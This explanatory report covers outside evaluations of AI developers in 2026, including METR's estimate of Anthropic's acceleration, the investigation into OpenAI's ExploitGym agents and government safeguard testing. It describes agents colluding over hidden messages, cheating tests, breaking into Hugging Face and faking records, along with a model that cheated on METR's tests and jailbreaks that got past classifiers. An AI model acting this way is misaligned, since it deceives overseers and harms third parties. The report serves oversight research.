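On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei committed Anthropic to this without waiting for its competitors. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he supported the idea too (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

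Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. As Anthropic summarizes it, the pledge is so vague that a company could claim to meet it by hiring a firm to test one model for a week, which would fall far short of what Amodei proposed.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that the six METR staff would have employee-like access, that the company would have no veto, and that redactions would be allowed only in narrow, agreed categories. In news coverage, Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasised that the company could not silence the evaluators, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) emphasised that it had kept the power to redact.

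The new terms were a clear improvement on METR's other recent work for Anthropic.

| Published in 2026 | Subject | METR's main evidence | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Claude Mythos 5.1, before release | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview, ten working days with the model | Edit it, subject to METR's approval |
| 20 October | Misalignment section of the August risk report | The internal version of the report | Veto it or redact any part |
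| 5 November | How far AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Internal data and about fifteen interviews over eleven weeks | Redact anything that was not public |

The Mythos 5.1 summary appeared in Anthropic's system card. METR (2026) wrote the first draft and approved the final version, but readers can't tell which sentences Anthropic changed in between.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. Before Anthropic announced its terms, Gyges objected that METR has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The objection about authority still holds, because Anthropic invited METR and could end the arrangement, whereas a bank cannot remove its supervisors. In September, when announcing its work with the consultancy Accenture, Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators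 should see or how they should report their findings.

Access also does little to help outsiders check the evaluators. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI-hosting company Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too. She had a stake in the question because Hugging Face was in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator, but METR's next publication showed why repeatability matters.

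### How fast is Anthropic improving its models?

The largest assessment so far concerns the risk that METR had accused Anthropic of overlooking in May. If AI helps build better AI, which then helps even more, progress could compound until people no longer have time to test each model before the next one arrives. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether Anthropic's progress had sped up and how much of the change was due to AI.

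METR worked on site at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, or roughly 28 person-weeks of work. METR interviewed Anthropic's staff and studied data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use within the company.

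METR also learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. Outsiders normally see only release dates, so they can't date a model that the company never released, or tell how long staff had been using a model before customers got it. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's records of their performance.

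The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly the scores rose before and after October 2025. For example, if the score rose by 10 points a year before then and 19 points a year afterward, the rate would be 1.9 times as high.

| Estimate | Recent rate compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
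| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index with other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so it understates how much the result depends on the choice of method. Brinsa reports that the lowest and highest figures came from changing an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A figure of 1.1 would mean there was hardly any acceleration.

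METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier results may have understated its progress, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

METR's overall judgement of about two also drew on non-public evidence. Most of the team agreed with it, and METR said it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, presents that range as a confidence interval, which makes an informal judgement look like a calculated result.

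The estimate applies only to tasks specified well enough for a program or a language model to grade. Progress on messier work, such as deciding which experiment to run next, may have been slower.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR confidently ruled out the explanation that Anthropic had begun increasing its training compute faster than before. With much less confidence, it guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. On a simple reading, if the rate of progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have improved its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI. METR thought other factors had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

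Anthropic's staff had not reached a consensus. In interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

In informal polls on the company's internal chat, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the figure were accurate, it would be consistent with the much lower estimate for the company. Suppose AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the other 45%, such as waiting for training runs to finish, unchanged. The company would then move only about twice as fast, because the whole job would take about half as long (0.45 + 0.55/12 ≈ 0.50).

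METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this could happen soon, and METR found no shortage of compute or data that would hold progress back. Mowshowitz takes the findings to suggest that AI could fully drive its own improvement in less than a year. He calls this a naive extrapolation, and it depends on a trend METR could not measure precisely.

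### The public and private versions of Anthropic's claim

On the same day, METR published a companion review comparing Anthropic's public statements about this risk with what it had written privately. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less definite in private. Its central estimate of the speed-up was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

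The public statement was true, since even Anthropic's private estimate was below two. But the difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty, and readers of the public report would have thought Anthropic was safely below the line. METR concluded that the report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

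An evaluator with access only to the models, however skilled, could not have discovered that Anthropic was less certain in private than in public.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR could share its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic could remove anything that was not public, although three weeks earlier it had announced much narrower categories for redaction. The difference may be because the work began in August, before the announcement.

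METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its policy on scaling up AI responsibly, made a similar argument on X. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

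Safety is a plausible reason for the redactions. If the evidence shows how to make AI research go faster, publishing it could speed up the race that Amodei wants to slow. But the redactions also protected Anthropic's lead over its competitors while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered without seeing the redacted evidence.

METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and noted that readers now had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". The problem is worse because, according to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Another expert might have arrived at 1.3 or 3 from the same evidence.

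Readers therefore have to trust that Anthropic gave METR accurate and representative data, that METR interpreted it well, and that the redactions did not hide a serious disagreement. METR's disclosures help readers most in judging the redactions. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's interpretation without publishing any secrets, much as the engineering colleges in Gujarat checked the auditors' work by repeating their measurements.

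### Changes at Anthropic

After Rein spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring systems, the company fixed some of the weaknesses he had found. METR (2026) also expected the attacks he had recorded to help improve the monitors. Neither organisation has shown how much harder the fixes made it for an agent to avoid detection.

Anthropic's August risk report discussed how far AI was speeding up research, a subject that METR had said was missing in May. Anthropic may have added it because of METR's criticism, or because the speed-up had become too large to ignore. McCandlish's reply to the November assessment, as Brinsa reports it, includes no promise to change anything.

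The clearest effect came while Anthropic was preparing material for METR, before METR had examined it. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by Claude models, which it had found through an AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests. In August, staff assembling transcripts for METR came across a set that the search had missed, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The set contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

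Anthropic notified the affected parties and widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

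## The investigation at OpenAI and its four embedded assessors

In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages, many of them containing ways to cheat on the test. About 700 went on to break into the AI-hosting company Hugging Face to look for clues about how ExploitGym was scored. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

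An outside test before release would not have covered most of these agents, because about 95% of them ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, but OpenAI had switched off its safeguards against hacking for the benchmark. This supports Apollo Research's argument that testing only finished models misses problems that start earlier.

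### Three visits instead of one

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they learned about the attack from six days at OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. On 29 July, while OpenAI's own inquiry was still under way, they agreed with the company on seven questions:

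- Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them only for testing?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did the agents do, and in what order?
- What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- How much did they work together?
- Did the benchmark itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

The first six questions resemble ones that METR had already proposed for similar investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, and the answer was useful, although the question could have been used to blame the benchmark. An estimated 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's tasks cannot be solved in the intended way, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually been working on one of those tasks.

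The original plan allowed two days on site. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, after their drafts pointed out how incomplete the data was.

| Visit | Agent transcripts | What the investigators learned |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | Too little for confident conclusions. The full set of messages arrived late on the last day. |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | The transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. |
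| 15–16 August | About 1,300 in total | The transcripts now covered more than 90%. Some agents had faked parts of their own records. |

The extra visits corrected mistakes. Until the third, the investigators thought that a name that kept appearing in the messages referred to a phase of a joint project. It was the name of an agent directing the work of hundreds of others.

They also tested whether the data was missing anything important, which auditors can rarely do. They picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and had an AI model search the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. The search found the exact action behind 93 messages and the likely author of six more. Only one message had no author in the transcripts, so few of the agents involved can have been missing from the data.

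On 3 August, between the first two visits, the investigators asked for broader data but offered to continue without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted, saying the data would take substantially longer to collect. It supplied most of the data only after a second draft disclosed that the transcripts covered a minority of the activity. The right to describe gaps in public may have given the investigators some leverage, though OpenAI may just have needed the extra time.

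### What the agreement left out

The investigators could not run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They had to request data and question staff to learn how OpenAI had assembled it. They spoke with nine researchers in some depth.

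OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The agreement also put these subjects out of scope:

- the agents' use of similar message boards during training, which went back to May
- the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after 13 July
- whether the misbehaviour was part of a broader pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
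- how the behaviour arose in training, and how to correct it
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how far the security breach extended
- the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and of its planned fixes.

Most of the agreed questions concern the agents' conduct, and the excluded subjects include several about OpenAI's own conduct. The findings therefore contain much about how the agents behaved but very little about whether OpenAI should have prevented the attack.

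The cut-off date also left some doubt about the evidence. OpenAI copied the agents' messages on 20 July. By then, agents had gained control of the system that stored the messages and could have deleted or changed some. Wijk and colleagues think this is unlikely, but they couldn't check because they had no transcripts from that final week.

OpenAI published its own account of the incident on 26 August, the same day as the investigators' report. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's account beforehand and had not agreed to check it. A reader who saw both could easily have assumed that one confirmed the other.

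### Who controlled the text

METR took no payment, as is its usual policy. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. The private version had more than a hundred direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, which paraphrases many of the others. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the redactions marked in the text.

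OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed the structure, emphasis and tone in response. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They say they stand by their conclusions.

That is an unusually candid admission that an evaluator who refuses fees still depends on goodwill. The pressure came from wanting to be invited back and wanting other companies to invite any evaluator at all.

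The published findings were unflattering to OpenAI, despite its influence over the text. Among agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in, even though they recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. A search for agents that tried to warn a human found none, though between three and six briefly considered it.

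### An AI model among its own transcripts

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so three people could not have read them in six days. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model that had also powered about 5% of the attackers. These analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only samples.

Some of the errors were ordinary. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes.

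The model's summaries also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent in the transcript. In one case, an attacking agent had given a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-sounding description, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had a second analysis agent review the case, and it answered that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, partly because other agents had approved it. The investigators considered the behaviour plainly malicious and deceptive.

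More troubling, the model may have deliberately misled the investigators. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had just helped other agents do things that they recognised in their own reasoning as forbidden, and reading about this might have made the analysis agents more inclined to protect the attackers. The investigators noticed no lies but were not confident they would have caught one.

These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained actions that agents had faked. A biased summary might omit such cases but is unlikely to contain invented ones, and the fakes the investigators found were small tests, obvious once someone looked. Findings that something did not happen are less secure. The conclusion that no agent warned a human, for example, depends on the model having searched properly. Wijk and colleagues also suspect that the summaries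 exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

Another developer's model would have had no part in the attack, but OpenAI would have had to show a competitor's system some of its most confidential data. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's own computers would avoid that problem but might make more mistakes.

### What a deep investigation costs

The investigators used free access to GPT-5.6 Sol worth about $400,000, or nearly $70,000 for each day on site. A second team repeating the investigation to check it would need a thousand times as much money as the measurements for a year's factory audit cost in Gujarat, plus staff pay.

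METR has enough funding to afford such a bill occasionally, but a university research group probably could not. Money alone would not have been enough, because OpenAI also had to raise the limit on the investigators' use of the model from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million.

The investigation took 18 person-days on site (three people for six days), compared with roughly 28 person-weeks for METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. A more rigorous inquiry into the Hugging Face attack would require considerably more resources. To learn how the behaviour arose, or how much further the agents might have gone, investigators would have to run experiments on the research model and its earlier checkpoints as well as read the records of what it had already done.

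### A good precedent or a short leash

Wijk and colleagues call the exercise "an excellent precedent" for independent investigations. OpenAI gave them access just over two weeks after the attack ended, while its own staff were still working out what had happened. It shared more than a thousand transcripts that it described as unredacted, and its researchers answered questions during a very busy period.

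The same arrangement tightly restricted the investigators. OpenAI chose the dates, supplied the data, had to approve every question and could remove anything not already public. This is a good precedent for speed and for sharing evidence, but a weaker one for independence. Another company could copy the restrictions, exclude its own conduct from the inquiry and hand over much less data.

A separate exercise did examine OpenAI's safeguards. From 21 July to 11 August, Rein and Kaufman tested the system that OpenAI uses to watch its internal agents for misbehaviour (*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, 2026). Rein had already attacked Anthropic's monitoring for METR, and Kaufman works for Redwood Research. They could read OpenAI's code and internal documents, interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers, and gave the company a 61-page internal report. They found gaps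 in the monitoring, which OpenAI says it has since widened (*How we detect frontier model misalignment*, October 2026). Some changes were already in progress during the tests, so the exercise may not be responsible for all of them.

### The agreements of November 2026

Both exercises were one-off projects. In September OpenAI published a list of what it wanted from outside assessors in future. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the list named four priority areas and seven principles, including that the company should have time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them.

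On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length.

| Assessor | Task | Access | Audience and publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and some staff | Two public reports |
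| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training by studying models' internal computations | Model internals, through Goodfire's own software | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then probably test the monitoring again | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Independent publication, subject to OpenAI's general terms |
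| Transluce | Judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected tests and past transcripts | A public report on released models, and a full version for a board committee |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results. Reward hacking means getting the reward without doing the task properly, and the ExploitGym agents were trying to do this. Under the general terms, OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask an assessor to delay publication.

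METR will study how a model behaves during training, a task close to what the agreement on the Hugging Face investigation left out. METR can decide what to look for, but it will initially examine only one training run, which OpenAI chose.

### Apollo's four claims

Apollo's assessment is the closest of the four to an audit in the strict sense, because it starts from claims that could turn out to be false. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) set them out six weeks before the agreement, and OpenAI adopted them with only small changes in wording. They concern subversion, which Apollo defines as a model's attempts to undermine its developer's control over it or over its successors:

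1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Demanding tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it while working inside the company.
4. If a model's reasoning turned to subversion, the developer would detect it.

The third claim depends on the fourth, because a company that finds no attempts in its records has learned little unless it has good reason to think it would have recognised one.

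The definition of subversion will matter too. In July, agents faked parts of their own records, which seems to qualify, but according to Wijk and colleagues, the reasoning they saw about faking transcripts concerned fooling the benchmark's scoring program, never people. The faking also happened in a test, so OpenAI could argue that it does not count against a claim about internal use. Apollo will have to decide such cases in a way that outsiders can follow.

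Apollo has six people and four months for the investigation. It will publish one report on training and one on the other three claims. OpenAI may redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain what it could not assess and how the redactions affect its conclusions.

Information from employees is subject to a stricter rule. Apollo can publish what staff say in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it, which the agreement calls attestation, or if Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo could publish that after finding the gap in the monitor's logs. Otherwise, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how the refusal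 limited its conclusions.

The rule has a sensible purpose, since an engineer may be mistaken or repeating a rumour. But it is most restrictive when something went wrong and left no record, which is when testimony is most valuable. Readers would then know that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, though not necessarily what.

### Goodfire and Transluce

Goodfire's work is second-party checking, because its main purpose is to help OpenAI's own researchers improve their models. Mowshowitz says it looks a lot like contract work, though he welcomes the extra help. He also cites a report in The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence, but it also has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI because it might one day sell itself to them.

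Transluce has a more conventional outside role, but OpenAI must approve the individuals it sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce plans to publish a record of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. If they disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or go directly to the committee.

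The pilot was due to start in early December, with a fuller assessment planned for early 2027. Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model but cannot publish results about it. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was also internal, so if Transluce found something similar in such a model, the public would not learn of it from Transluce's report.

### Measured against Altman's pledge

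On 12 September Sam Altman promised outside evaluators employee-like access, but none of the four agreements clearly provides it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

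Apollo's terms differ greatly from ordinary employment. OpenAI approves in advance which staff Apollo may talk to. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. Anthropic, by contrast, encourages its staff to talk freely to METR's researchers.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list or ask OpenAI for a formal statement about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

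Both descriptions can be accurate. An assessor may see very sensitive material about one training run and still be unable to find out what is happening elsewhere in the company. That access is enough to check a particular claim, but it is much less useful for discovering problems that nobody has thought to ask about. Discovering such problems was the main attraction of employee-like access. Von Arx made a similar point about interviews, saying that employees "help you find your blind spots".

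Mowshowitz is pleased that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners, but he says it has not kept Altman's promise. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, a much vaguer pledge, and did not mention Altman's. This looks like a retreat to him, although he hopes the pilot will lead to something closer to the original promise. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned in September that such programmes might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or companies ignored their findings.

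### The dismissal of three safety researchers

The rules about talking to staff matter more because of a dispute the month before. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns or speaking out.

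The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company told him that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what information the three shared and what the policies allowed. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to control how sensitive information leaves the company, and an employee can break a reasonable rule while doing useful safety work. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, other OpenAI engineers who have heard Korbak's may decide that talking to an evaluator isn't worth the risk.

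An approved list could reassure the people on it that the company had authorised them to talk, but it could also make everyone else more cautious. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions of the November agreements unacceptable.

Wijk and colleagues praised the OpenAI researchers they spoke to as forthcoming, but those conversations preceded the dismissals. If staff have become more guarded since then, the new assessors may not be able to detect it. Apollo can report when OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, but it cannot count the employees who chose to say nothing.

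## Government testers in Britain and the United States

Government testers have mostly depended on developers' consent, just as METR and Apollo Research have. Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, but neither country gave its institute the power to demand access to a model, a power the European Commission now has.

Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American institute, part of NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. By November 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

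The British and American institutes began with very different resources. Britain's AI Security Institute grew out of a taskforce with £100 million of government money, and reports that it had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American institute that year.

The American institute announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, the institute added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and had by then renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes these five companies as all the major American developers, which leaves out Meta. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says that the tests focus on hacking,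 biological threats and chemical weapons.

The British institute has also worked with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release in late 2024. They were still working together in July 2026, when they found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model, was worse at hacking than the leading closed American models.

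### Flaws that the companies repaired

In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described flaws that government testers had found in their products. Several were universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards for many different forbidden requests.

| Tester | Flaw | What the company says it did |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Two security holes in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user | Fixed them within one business day |
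| British institute | More than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse | Changed product settings and enforcement, and retrained some classifiers |
| Both | A false note saying a human had reviewed the content got past Anthropic's classifiers | Patched the flaw |
| Both | A universal jailbreak hid harmful exchanges from Anthropic's classifiers by encoding them | Restructured the safeguards |

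The first case shows how much skill such work can take. CAISI initially thought that other protections in ChatGPT Agent would stop attackers from exploiting the two security holes. CAISI then combined the holes with an attack that hijacks the AI agent itself. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), the combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites they had logged into.

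Both companies gave the testers access that customers don't get, including to unfinished safeguards and versions of models with protections removed. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that live scores from the company's classifiers helped testers refine their attacks.

Nearly all these details come from the companies, which chose the examples to publish. The institutes confirmed the work only in general terms. NIST said the companies had made "concrete security improvements" as a result of CAISI's work. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirmed the depth of its access and directed readers to the companies' posts, but named no flaws. The British institute's opinion that OpenAI's safeguards had become substantially stronger appears in OpenAI's post, not its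 own.

This is still some of the clearest evidence that outside testing leads to repairs. The testers reported specific vulnerabilities and the company fixed them, whereas judging whether the facial analysis audits had caused later improvements required a comparison group. No one knows how many attacks the fixes prevented.

It is less clear how long such repairs help. When the British institute tested the safeguards of GPT-5.6, a family of models that OpenAI released in July 2026, it found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the company worked to block each one, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones. The testers could see which messages the safeguards had flagged and why, so a criminal without that information would probably need longer.

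### Washington and the release of GPT-5.6

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on testing advanced models. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, officials were to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before trusted partners received it. The order explicitly did not authorise mandatory licensing.

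The framework did not exist yet when OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6 later that month. Two White House offices asked the company to release the model first to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the offices made the request because the model was similar in ability to Anthropic's Mythos, whose hacking abilities had alarmed officials.

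About 20 partners got the preview. Stan (2026) writes in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* that the government approved each partner by name. OpenAI described a looser process in which it shared names and the government gave feedback. CAISI then ran more tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The models went on general release on 9 July.

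News outlets reported that the government had cleared the release. A White House official disputed this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted."

The official was right about the order, but OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as mandatory. Earlier in June the Commerce Department had used export controls to cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's best models, and Anthropic had taken them offline. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, called the result an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*).

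The government had published no standard for the model to meet, so the clearance was not strictly an audit, and outsiders could not tell what result would have delayed the release further. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House had completed its framework by early August. The White House had still not published the framework in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

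### A model that cheated on its test

More is public about the tests that METR, Apollo Research and the British institute ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in the family. METR published its own report, and the other two sets of results appear in OpenAI's system card.

| Tester | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR | How long a software task can the model complete? | No reliable answer, because the model cheated |
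| Apollo Research | Does it scheme, deceive or hide its abilities? | No evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than from earlier models |
| British institute | Does it sabotage AI safety research? | No confirmed case unless the sabotage had already begun |
| British institute | Can monitors catch it misbehaving? | Yes if they read its reasoning, much less reliably if they see only its actions |

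METR usually measures a model by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often got its results by breaking the rules. On one task it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to mark it. On another it extracted the source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

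The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

None of the three ways to score a stolen answer is satisfactory. Counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task without cheating. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving out these attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the middle interval is so wide.

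METR considered none of these figures robust. Its main conclusion, that the model could not fully automate AI research, relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. The test METR had designed to measure the model independently therefore contributed little to that conclusion.

OpenAI suggested that the cheating might come from training the model to be persistent. METR thought the wording of the tasks could also affect it. The British institute's results fit that possibility, since in its hacking tests GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12% of attempts, slightly less than the 15% for GPT-5.5. The institute reported in July 2026 finding cheating in all of its hacking evaluations.

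METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved. If OpenAI could catch this, METR reasoned, it would probably also catch something worse, such as a model systematically seeking power. But a later model that misbehaved less could either be safer or have learned to avoid detection. METR acknowledged that a test before release could not tell which without deep access to the company's internal systems.

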